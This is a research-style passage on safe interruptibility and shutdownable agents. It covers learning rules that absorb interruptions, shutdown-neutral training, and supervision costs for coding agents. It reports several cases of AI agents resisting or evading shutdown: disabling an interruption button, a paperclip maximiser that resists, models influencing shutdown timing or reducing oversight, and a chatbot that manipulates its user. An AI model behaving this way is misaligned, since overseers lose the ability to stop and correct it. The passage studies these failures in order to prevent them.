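The agents in these models start out with a utility function and a set of probabilities. The warehouse robot in the rain learns by trial and error instead, and people may interrupt it hundreds of times as it learns. Orseau and Armstrong argue that it drifts indoors because it learns from the interruptions as if they were part of its environment.

Their first step is to move the interruption out of the environment and into the robot. Instead of a person picking it up, a signal makes the robot itself take the action "go back inside", as if it had decided to. If π is the robot's own policy, the interruption operator turns it into

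INT(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h).

This gives the probability that the robot takes action a after a history h of actions and observations. π_INT is the policy it follows when interrupted, such as stepping back from a cliff edge. I(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether an interruption is called for, and θ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect.

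The cap exists because the robot needs some experience of what happens without an interruption. If the robot can see the weather and the operator stops it on every wet trip, it never learns the reward for carrying a box in the rain. θ therefore starts below 1 and rises towards it, so the robot ignores some stops early on by design.

One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove adequate is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t counts the robot's steps and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of stops after a million steps. That would be a serious drawback in an emergency button, although a smaller c reduces it. They leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

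Safe interruptibility guarantees that the agent's own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The paper's two-state example shows that this can differ from the policy that collects the most reward under the interruptions that actually happen. In that example, the agent gives each reward half the weight of the one before.

- In state 1, action a pays 1 and leads to state 2. Action b pays 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1.
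- In state 2, action a pays 1 again. But people may interrupt the agent there, and an interruption forces it to take action b, which pays nothing.

If nobody interrupts, always choosing a is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Always choosing b is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time in state 2, choosing a is worth less than 1.75.

An agent that takes the interruptions into account will therefore choose b forever. It maximises its reward by learning to avoid state 2, so nobody interrupts it again. A safely interruptible agent keeps choosing a and accepts less than 1.75, although 1.8 was available.

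### Which learning rules absorb the interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, and add a variant of their own called Safe-Sarsa. All three keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves the relevant entry part of the way towards a target:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × target.

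α is the learning rate, which controls how far the entry moves. The target is the reward r that the agent just received, plus a discounted estimate of what the next state s′ is worth. The algorithms differ only in how they make that estimate.

| Algorithm | Target | Action used to value the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | The best one available |
| Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a_next) | The one the agent actually took, forced or not |
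| Safe-Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | One drawn from the agent's own policy |

In the warehouse example, we can ignore discounting by setting γ to 1. The robot has already learned that carrying in a box is worth 1 and that coming back with nothing is worth 0. It currently values going out at 1, and its learning rate is 0.1. It goes out in the rain, and the operator's signal makes it come back with nothing.

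- Under Q-learning, the target is 1, because carrying a box was the best action available. The value of going out stays at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.
- Under Sarsa, the target is 0, because the robot actually came back with nothing. The value falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
- Under Safe-Sarsa, the robot asks what its own policy would have done. Except when it is exploring at random, the answer is to carry the box, so the value stays at 1.

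Rain stops half the trips, so the Sarsa estimate drifts towards 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the robot soon stays indoors, while the other two robots keep going out. All three had the same experiences and differ only in whether their calculations included the forced action.

This protection depends on interruptions replacing the agent's action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes an environment where an agent must pass through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points. Half the time, an interruption in the corridor holds the agent in place until the episode ends, and the agent loses a point for every step it waits. A button off to one side disables the interruptions. Here the interruption is part of the environment, so an agent that maximises reward goes out of its way to press the button. According to the paper, policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly, are not safely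 interruptible as they stand, though a simple change sometimes makes them so.

Arbital argues that the results for Q-learning depend on the algorithm's assumption that the agent will always take the best action next, which means the agent "cannot conceive of being interrupted". Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of their result for an idealised agent that can learn to behave well in any deterministic computable environment, but Arbital argues that this proof relies on the same assumption. A more general agent would probably understand that people can switch it off and that this affects its goals. It might also be able to rewrite its own code, which the proofs don't consider. The objection seems to me to limit what the theorems show about advanced systems, but they still hold for the algorithms they cover.

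### Why deleting the interrupted episodes doesn't help

Deleting the record of every interrupted episode, so that the agent learns only from the rest, does not remove the bias that interruptions introduce. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a small example. An agent first chooses between actions a and b. Action b is worth γ/2. Action a leads to a fork where chance picks the branch. The average payoff at the fork is 1/3, so a is worth γ/3 and b is the better choice.

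Suppose people interrupt the agent every time it enters one of the two branches, and delete the episode. The only surviving records of action a come from the other branch, which gives a reward of 2/3. The agent now values a at 2γ/3 and switches to it. This is the wrong policy, and it takes the agent into the interrupted branch more often than before. Collecting more data doesn't help, because people delete the new interrupted episodes too. The bias can persist even if they occasionally don't interrupt.

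Deleting an episode removes facts about the world along with the interruption. If the warehouse robot lost its records of every wet trip, it would conclude that it never rains outside. Q-learning avoids this by keeping the interrupted steps and leaving the forced action out of its estimate of future reward.

### The assumption that the reward is correct

Orseau and Armstrong assume from the outset that the operator has designed "a correct reward function for the task", and the case for ignoring the stops depends on this assumption.

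Suppose the designers did forget about the motors, and the damage makes a completed trip in the rain really worth −3. An average trip is then worth (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so the robot should stay in and sort boxes. The Q-learning robot still values going out at 1, even after a thousand stops, because it could learn about the damage only from the reward function, which omits it. The Sarsa robot stays indoors, which happens to be better than always going out, but it does so because it counted the rewards it lost when stopped, and it has learned nothing about motors.

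Soares and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the goal may be wrong. They describe U_N as the programmers' first attempt to state their goals, and call it "potentially flawed, and therefore untrusted". Yet their agent learns no more about its goal from a stop than a Q-learning robot does. They want an agent that lets people intervene, so they leave the programmers to find and fix the flaw once the agent is off.

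### What the agent can still learn and know

All of these agents can have information about the stop itself. A Q-learning robot updates its table during an interruption as usual. If the forced action takes it back through a covered passage, it can learn where the passage leads and use it later to carry more boxes. It can also learn that coming back empty-handed earns no reward. But it doesn't lower its estimate of the value of going out because somebody made it turn back.

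Safe interruptibility is also a guarantee about the long run. Orseau and Armstrong allow interruptions to bias the agent's choices while it is learning, as long as the bias disappears in the limit, so a robot that has been running for a week may still be biased.

The indifferent agent can have much more information, since it needs a probability for each observation, including a button press, to calculate its compensation. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) extends the compensating term to agents that act over many time steps. In its toy universe, the agent avoids lobbying people about when to press the button, even though its calculations include an exact prediction of when they will. The paper notes that this prediction does influence the agent's actions in some corner cases.

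An indifferent agent could predict that its operator will stop it in the rain, and could even know why, but that knowledge never changes its goal, so it carries on as before after a restart. A basic Q-learning agent also carries on as before, but it has no model of the operator's reasons.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

A newer design reaches a similar result by changing the agent's preferences about how long it runs. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may prefer one ten-step run to another, but it has no preference between any ten-step run and any twenty-step run.

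Thornley defines "preference" by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. He argues that an agent with no preference about how long it runs before shutdown still won't, in practice, choose at random whether to resist shutdown. This is because a competent agent gives some probability to every length of run whatever it does, and its actions change how likely each length is. With a further condition on how it chooses, it will never sacrifice anything merely to shift probability from one length to another.

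His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but makes a later shutdown much more likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shut down early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shut down later | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing it. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 in a short life, and 3 rather than 2 in a long one, so the agent allows it.

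In this example, learning that people want a shutdown changes only the probabilities of the two lengths, and the agent disregards those probabilities. The design is attractive because the agent doesn't have to ask or care why people want the shutdown. Thornley offers it as a third line of defence in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. If such an agent did care about its user's wishes, it could still treat a request as information about them, but its willingness to stop wouldn't depend on that.

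The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. The agent plays the same small maze many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. Its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the current run, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available and m is the most it could collect in a life of this length. λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long life in its first four runs has its reward multiplied by 0.81 if it does so again in the fifth, and by about 1.23 if it switches. But the agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply take turns. The best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible within it.

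*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) showed that simple agents could learn this behaviour in such mazes. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) then tested more capable agents on 200 mazes they had not seen in training. On a scale where 1 means an even chance of each length, these agents scored 0.75 and 0.77, depending on the training algorithm, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. They also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the agents trained with an ordinary reward.

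Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. On 1,000 test questions, it chose the longer life 436 times and the shorter one 564 times, and it always picked the best coin available for the length it chose. The version trained with an ordinary reward chose the longer life every time.

The evidence about shutdown itself is weaker. In 100 scenarios where a model could gain by influencing a human overseer and reducing oversight, the ordinary version did so 91% of the time and the newly trained one 47%. The drop is large, but 47% is close to a coin toss, so the model may have been carrying over its habit of choosing at random. Later experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* look better. When models could influence the timing of shutdown by giving something up, training reduced the average probability that they did so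 from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts for both models before training, and almost never afterwards. Under the theory, however, such an agent should never give anything up to influence shutdown.

Thorstad objects that the design sacrifices too much performance. A neutral agent presses the delay button only half the time, even if pressing it would let the agent collect a hundred times as many coins. He compares its reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely.

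Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that the reasoning fails only for someone who would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. His agent has no corresponding preference for a long life over a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of irrationality but not the complaint about lost performance. On performance, he argues that a deployed agent would behave like a person who is certain they can't affect when they die but who can still work effectively until then. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured usefulness only relative to the length each agent chose, and leave testing this broader claim to future work.

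## Repeated errors and the burden of constant supervision

In the one-round crate game, stopping the robot saves the crates whether or not it learns anything. Its failure to learn does harm only when the same situation comes up again.

### The cost of a hundred rounds

Suppose the operator really is saving the crates, so crushing a stack always costs her 20. A new stack turns up every round, and every round the robot announces that it will crush it. She stops it 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time she is busy or looking the wrong way, and the robot takes her silence as permission. Each stop costs 0.5 in lost time. If the robot learns nothing, its expected loss per round is

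0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 0.475 + 1 = 1.475,

or 147.5 over 100 rounds. About two-thirds of this comes from the five stacks it can expect to crush, and the rest is the cost of stopping it 95 times.

Now take a robot that gives up crushing crates after the first stop that reaches it, and call its total expected loss L. The first round costs 1.475 on average, as before. There is also a 5% chance that the operator misses it, in which case the robot starts the next round no wiser:

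L = 1.475 + 0.05 × L, so L = 1.475 / 0.95 ≈ 1.55.

The result is sensitive to how much the operator misses:

| Cases missed | Loss per round without learning | Over 100 rounds | Total if the robot learns from its first stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.695 | 69.5 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 1.475 | 147.5 | 1.55 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 440 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 1,025 | 20.5 |

The difference between the two robots' losses also depends on how often stacks turn up. If there is only one stack, both robots lose 1.475. The robot that doesn't learn has lost 14.75 after ten stacks and 1,475 after a thousand, while the robot that learns has still lost only about 1.55.

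The comparison favours the learning robot because it assumes that one press is enough to teach the right lesson and that nobody modifies the other robot between rounds. An operator who had stopped that robot at ten stacks in a row would probably ask an engineer to reprogram it or to add a separate module that learns from stops.

The losses so far come only from stops and crushed crates, but the operator also has to watch the robot when it is doing nothing wrong. Suppose each round of watching adds a loss of 0.05, and a stack she wants to keep turns up once in 50 rounds. Watching then adds 2.5 for every such stack, which is more than the 1.475 lost to stops and misses. It is still worthwhile, because leaving the robot alone would mean a loss of 20. But if those stacks turn up less than about once in 370 rounds, watching loses more than it saves. A sensible operator would then stop watching,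 and the robot would crush every one of those stacks. If it had learned from an earlier stop, she could safely leave it alone with crates, but not with anything it hadn't yet made a mistake with.

### Being told to stop and knowing when to stop

Carey and Everitt separate two ways in which an agent might end up stopped whenever it should be. Under the first, which they call shutdown instructability, the agent relies on a person to tell it. The definition has three conditions:

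- The agent is obedient, meaning that P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. Because of the do-notation, this covers requests that the overseer would never normally make.
- It ensures that the overseer is vigilant, so she never fails to ask for a shutdown that is needed.
- It is cautious, meaning that the expected utility of shutting it down is never below zero, where zero is some neutral level. Without this condition, an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. A robot might lean a heavy shelf against its own back, for example, so that nobody dares to halt it.

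An agent that meets all three conditions is beneficial, here meaning that the person's expected utility is at least zero. This holds because the vigilant overseer asks for shutdown wherever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the obedient agent complies. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution guarantees that stopping is worth at least zero.

The other property is shutdown alignment. A shutdown-aligned agent stops whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, whether or not anybody asks it to. If it is also cautious, it is beneficial too.

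Every shutdown-instructable agent is shutdown aligned, because the agent and its vigilant overseer together always bring about a shutdown when one is needed. The reverse holds only under certain conditions. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned agent must also listen to its overseer if it is cautious, doesn't shut down every time, can reliably shut down when it decides to, and is uncertain enough about what she values. An agent that can't tell when it should stop has to find out from someone who can. Even then, the result guarantees only a weaker form of obedience, limited to requests that actually arise.

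Instructability requires constant supervision because the vigilance condition must hold with probability one. The operator who misses 5% of cases doesn't meet it. Carey and Everitt show that if vigilance lapses at all, however rarely, there are possible human values under which the loss is as large as you like. In the crate example, a 5% miss rate causes an average loss of 1 per round when the harm is 20, but the average loss would be 1,000 per round if the harm were 20,000.

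An overseer who knows little about what the agent is going to do can compensate by stopping it more often. If she always asked for shutdown, she would count as vigilant but would get no work out of the agent. Carey and Everitt note that the more she knows about what the agent is going to do, the fewer requests she needs to make. She therefore has to either pay close attention to the agent or lose some of its work.

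Shutdown alignment removes much of this burden, but the agent needs some way to know when to stop. Carey and Everitt expect that in practice it would infer people's preferences from earlier interactions or other data. The robot that gives up crushing crates after being stopped once is a very simple example. From then on it is shutdown aligned with respect to crates, and the operator no longer has to watch for that error. A robot that learns nothing from being stopped lacks one way of becoming shutdown aligned, and it will keep depending on her supervision unless it learns another way.

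The drawback of shutdown alignment is that it preserves less human control. Carey and Everitt test for control by supposing that the overseer's wishes change and she changes her instructions to match. An agent is "non-obstructive" if she would still do at least as well as if it had shut down. They prove that an agent passes this test, for every change that leaves her as vigilant as before, if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance. Shutdown alignment alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will pass.

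One counterexample is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It has worked out what the user really wants, so it still shuts down whenever it should. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's behaviour would have an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown. Similarly, a robot that correctly believes some crates are worthless could ignore an order to stop without doing any harm, but only until the person who gave it starts saving those crates.

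### Copies and restarts

One operator can perhaps watch one robot, but software is easy to copy, and every copy that doesn't learn repeats the same error. If a thousand robots each met a hundred stacks and never learned, they would lose 147,500 in total. If each learned separately from its own first stop, they would lose about 1,550. If what the first robot learned were shared with all the others before they met a stack, the fleet would lose about 1.55.

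Restarts matter for the same reason. A learning robot whose memory is wiped every ten rounds has to learn the same lesson ten times in a hundred rounds, and loses about 15.5. If its memory were wiped after every round, it would lose the full 147.5, the same as a robot that never learns.

Coding agents, which use a language model to write and run software, often behave like the robot with the wiped memory. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 32 long transcripts of people working with such agents and found 142 cases where they could match a user's correction with behaviour that violated it. From these they built 19 new tasks containing 29 checks on whether an agent followed the user's preferences, and ran them on six models. Without the old corrections, the agents passed 31.6% of the checks. This rose to 42.5% with a memory tool called Mem0, and to 55% when the model was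 given the complete list of rules. So the agents often repeated the behaviour even when they had been given the correction. These users had explained in words what they wanted, and it is hard to see how a stop command without an explanation would have done better.

Keeping a record of a failure can even make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models on tasks that involved calling software tools. All six became more likely to write the same call again when the failed call and its error message were left in the transcript. They reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items after the failure, compared with 0% before it. Larger models may well behave differently.

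In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for misbehaviour in about 43,000 recorded runs of a coding agent at Meta. The model flagged 29% of them, and in 16% of runs the agent had not followed instructions. They describe 8,000 runs as a tenth of the daily traffic, so the agent would fail to follow instructions in nearly 13,000 runs a day. These were not all the same mistake, but a newer model had some of the same problems and got stuck in loops slightly more often than the older one.

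Nanda and colleagues also built an automatic observer that detects misbehaviour and sends the agent advice. In a 15-day trial on half of the traffic, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session. The advice goes only into the record of that run, so the agent can make the same mistake in the next run and need the same advice again.

### How often people interrupt coding agents

Coding agents are also the best source of evidence on the burden of supervision, because many people use them and the software records what they do. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

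The largest counts come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. People who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Yet experienced users also let the agent run with no manual approval more often, in over 40% of sessions for people with 750 sessions of experience, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

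*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they let it finish and then objected, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. At about 13 prompts per session, that is roughly one interruption every two sessions and six later objections in each session. Objecting afterwards is fine for a bad edit that the user can discard, but it can't undo physical damage, such as crates that the robot has already crushed.

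An interruption doesn't always mean that the agent did something wrong. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user had simply had enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves. These figures don't show how many interruptions repeated an earlier one for the same fault, which would be the most useful measure of what is lost when an agent doesn't learn.

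A low rate of interruption could also mean either that the agent rarely goes wrong or that nobody is looking. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which fits the first explanation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes something that fits the second, "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

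*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, but 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully weren't significantly less likely to do this (61%, against 67% of the rest). Most developers (63%) rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, though 83% said that agents reduced their workload overall. The sample wasn't representative, and people may not report their own habits accurately, but the answers suggest that most of the burden comes from watching and checking, which a count of interruptions leaves out.

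The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) monitored the agent as it worked, but they also set limits beforehand, planned with it and reviewed its output afterwards. Many users would rather not monitor continuously. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

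In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent ones, and were often highly confident when they did. A 5% miss rate may therefore be optimistic for errors that look like good work.

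The miss rate probably also changes over time. In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people said they checked an agent less once it had done well for a while, and paid attention again after an obvious failure. An operator who has stopped the robot at forty stacks in a row will presumably be ready for the next one. She is more likely to miss a mistake that comes once in five hundred rounds.

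### When repetition is acceptable

A defender of the non-learning designs could reply that none of this matters much if stops are cheap, rare or unrelated to the task.

Letting people undo the harm would reduce the robot's losses more than eliminating the loss from each stop. If stops caused no loss, the robot would still lose 100 over 100 rounds through the cases that the operator misses. If a crushed stack meant a loss of 1 instead of 20, the robot would lose 52.5 over the same period, mostly from the stops. In much of today's use, people seem able to undo the harm. Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. When a coding agent keeps using the wrong naming convention, for example, the repeated error is mostly a nuisance.

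With a single machine, the rarity of a situation limits the risk it poses. But if each of 10,000 robots meets a certain situation once a year, the fleet meets it about 27 times a day, and each time the person in charge may never have seen it before.

The warehouse robot loses nothing by not learning from its stops in the rain, provided that the rain does it no damage, because those stops are unrelated to its task. The same is true of maintenance, since a robot halted for an oil change has made no error to repeat. But Orseau and Armstrong open their paper with an operator who presses a button to prevent "a harmful sequence of actions", and that stop is a response to the agent's behavior.

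Their assumption of a correct reward function also applies to this case. Suppose the robot ignores stops but learns from results, and its reward function includes the loss of 20 for a crushed stack. On average, it will get through 19 stops before the operator misses one. It then crushes a stack and never does it again, for a total loss of about 19 × 0.5 + 20 = 29.5. That is far better than 147.5, but still 19 times the loss if it had learned from the first stop. A more careful operator slows this learning down. If she missed only 1% of cases, the robot would lose about 44 over 100 rounds, because it would take longer to reach a case where nobody stopped it. If the reward function leaves out the value of the crates, the robot never learns to avoid crushing them, and the loss goes back to 147.5.

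A robot can lose even more by learning from an unrelated stop. Suppose the crates are worthless after all, so crushing a stack is worth 10, and someone halts the robot once because it's time for lunch. If the robot gives up crushing crates because of that, it loses 10 in each of the 99 rounds that follow, or 990 in total.

Whether it should give up after one stop depends on p, the probability that the stop was about the crates. If it carries on under the same operator, it loses 1.475 a round if the crates matter and gains about 10 if they don't. Giving up is better only when

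1.475 × p > 10 × (1 − p),

which means that p has to be above about 87%. Good supervision makes it safer to ignore an ambiguous stop, since somebody will usually catch the error next time. With nobody watching, each repeated error costs the full 20, and the robot should give up if p is above one third.

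## Why a bare stop does not say what went wrong

After a single stop, the warehouse robot should give up crushing crates only if the stop was probably about the crates, and there are many other possible explanations, such as a lunch break. The table lists six things that could lead someone to press the button as the robot is about to crush a stack, and what the robot should do once it restarts.

| Cause of the stop | Example | What the robot should do later |
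|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The robot cares most about floor space, and the operator cares more about her crates | Value stored things more, including things other than crates |
| Wrong belief about the facts | The robot shares her goals but took full crates for empty ones | Keep the goal and check the contents first |
| Bad moment | Somebody is standing next to the stack | Crush the crates once the person has moved |
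| Maintenance | The robot is due for an oil change | Carry on exactly as before |
| Operator's mistake | She meant to stop the robot in the next aisle | Carry on, perhaps after checking with her |
| Someone else's interest | She has no use for the crates, but they belong to the firm next door | Leave that firm's property alone, without changing its view of what she wants |

The robot should halt in all six cases, but what it should do afterwards depends on the cause, and confusing the causes can do harm. If somebody was standing too close and the robot concludes that it has the wrong goal, it will permanently leave worthless crates in place. The opposite mistake is worse, because a robot that has the wrong goal but thinks it only picked a bad moment will wait until nobody is near enough to stop it and then crush the stack.

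The first two causes are also easy to confuse, but they differ in how widely the lesson applies. A robot that misread a label needs to read labels more carefully, whereas one that undervalues stored things may be about to throw out the filing cabinets too.

Bayes' rule shows why the press alone doesn't help the robot choose between causes. For any two causes A and B,

P(A | stop) / P(B | stop) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(stop | A) / P(stop | B)].

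Suppose the robot starts out thinking that a misread label is twice as likely as a wrong goal, and that the operator would be equally likely to stop it in either case. A stop makes both causes more probable, because it is evidence that something is wrong, but a misread label is still twice as likely as a wrong goal.

The robot can better infer the reason for a stop if it also considers the circumstances. A stop just as somebody walks up to the stack suggests bad timing, and one at the hour of the weekly oil change suggests maintenance. But the circumstances can be the same for a wrong goal and a misread label, since in both cases the robot is about to crush something the operator wants to keep.

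### Interruptions without explanations

Records of coding agents show a similar mixture of causes. In Anthropic's breakdown of interruptions, the largest group is those where the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, a category that combines wrong facts with wrong goals. In another 5% of interruptions, the user changed the requirements partway through, so those agents may well have started with the right goal. The five reasons Anthropic lists add up to 68%, so less common causes account for almost a third of interruptions.

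Baumann and colleagues also found that users changed their goals partway through 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8% of other sessions. Suppose instead that a user whose goal hasn't changed interrupts the agent, then sends the original request again, word for word, with no explanation. The agent can infer that the user still wants the same thing, but it can't tell whether it was too slow, started in the wrong place or did nothing wrong.

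An outside observer can also have trouble telling why a session was stopped. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each session, then read the 50 lowest-rated sessions themselves. The most common problems included interruptions that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. They suggest that such ratings could help train future models. But if some of those users had been called away, a model trained on the ratings would learn to avoid whatever the agent was doing when they left.

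### A maintenance stop in numbers

The crate example can show how much one unrelated cause of stops confuses the inference. As before, there is a 0.7 probability that the crates are worthless (+10 for crushing them) and a 0.3 probability that the operator is saving them (−20). She is rational, so she stops the robot only in the second case. This time, a maintenance system also halts the robot 10% of the time, whatever it is doing.

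If crushing is bad, a stop is certain. If crushing is good, only maintenance can cause a stop, so the probability is 0.1. After an unexplained stop, the probability that crushing is bad is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.3 / 0.37 ≈ 0.81,

and the expected value of crushing the crates is

0.81 × (−20) + 0.19 × 10 ≈ −14.3.

Before the stop, it was +1.

If somebody tells the robot that the stop was for maintenance, the calculation changes. Maintenance is equally likely whether the crates are worthless or not, so the probability is

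(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.3,

and the expected value goes back to +1. One word from a mechanic has moved the robot's estimate by more than 15 points.

The size of the effect depends on how often maintenance happens:

| Chance of a maintenance halt | Belief that crushing is bad, after an unexplained stop | Expected value of crushing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | −20 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −19.3 |
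| 10% | 0.81 | −14.3 |
| 50% | 0.46 | −3.8 |
| 90% | 0.32 | +0.3 |
| 100% | 0.3 | +1 |

The robot treats the stop as a reason to leave the crates alone until maintenance is frequent enough to halt it about 86% of the time. The same numbers apply if an operator stops the robot by accident instead, provided she does so only when the crates are worthless.

Given what the robot knows, 0.81 is the right answer. But 19% of its unexplained stops come when the crates are worthless, and each of those stops moves its estimate further from the truth. So an agent that learns from stops can draw the wrong conclusion even with an accurate model of its operator and of the maintenance schedule. A robot whose model leaves out maintenance does worse, because after one stop it becomes certain that its operator wants the crates.

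A second stop helps if maintenance halts happen at random. Two in a row have a probability of 0.01, so after two unexplained stops over the same stack, the robot's belief that crushing is bad rises to 0.98. If she lets it go ahead the second time, the belief falls to 0. The robot gets this second round of evidence only if it proposes crushing the crates again, so if it wrongly gives up after the first stop, it will never find out.

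### What a stated reason is worth

Suppose the robot later comes across another stack like the first, when nobody is around to ask. After an unexplained stop it leaves the stack alone, which is worth 0. Maintenance accounts for 27% of stops (0.1 / 0.37). If people always tell the robot the cause, it crushes the second stack after those stops, for an expected gain of 1, and correctly leaves it alone after the rest. The explanation is therefore worth about 0.27 per stop for each later stack the robot has to handle alone.

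If the robot can ask the operator, however, and we leave aside any further maintenance halts, it does equally well whether or not it heard why it had to stop. When asking carries no penalty, a rational person's answer makes up for the missing explanation. For a robot that never heard the reason, asking her about the second stack is worth 0.19 × 10 ≈ 1.89. A robot that did hear the reason asks only if the stop was for maintenance. Asking is then worth 7, so its average value is 0.27 × 7 ≈ 1.89.

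However, a robot that knows the cause of a stop has to ask the operator a question after only 27% of stops, while one that doesn't has to ask every time. If we count the operator's lost time as 0.5 per question, explaining the stop saves about 0.36 on average. This is small for one robot and one stack, but it grows with the number of stacks and with how busy the operator is.

All this assumes that the stated reason is true. Suppose that when the operator is saving the crates and no maintenance is due, she still says "maintenance" 10% of the time to avoid a discussion. The robot then hears that word 19% of the time when crushing is bad and 10% of the time when it is good, so its belief after hearing it is

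(0.3 × 0.19) / (0.3 × 0.19 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.45.

Crushing the crates is now worth about −3.5, so a robot acting on its own would not crush them. Even this little dishonesty makes the explanation useless to the robot.

### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want

The calculations so far assume that the operator stops the robot when stopping is good for her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, conclude that a machine could not work this out by watching her unless it already assumed it.

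They describe a person by two things that nobody can observe directly. One is a reward function R, which represents what she wants. The other is a planner p, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases and slips. Her policy π, which is what she actually does in each situation, is the result of applying one to the other:

π = p(R).

The machine sees only the human's policy π and has to infer the planner p and the reward function R behind it. For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

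Suppose the robot knows exactly when the operator presses the button. She always presses it when the crates are full and never when they are empty. At least four explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the robot should do with full crates |
|---|---|---|
| To keep full crates | She picks what she likes best | Leave them alone |
| To have full crates crushed | She picks what she likes least | Crush them |
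| Nothing in particular | She presses out of habit | It makes no difference |
| To press the button whenever crates are full | She does whatever pleases her at once | Let her press it |

All four predict the same presses, so a thousand more observations wouldn't help the robot decide between them. Whatever the robot does, some set of wishes that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

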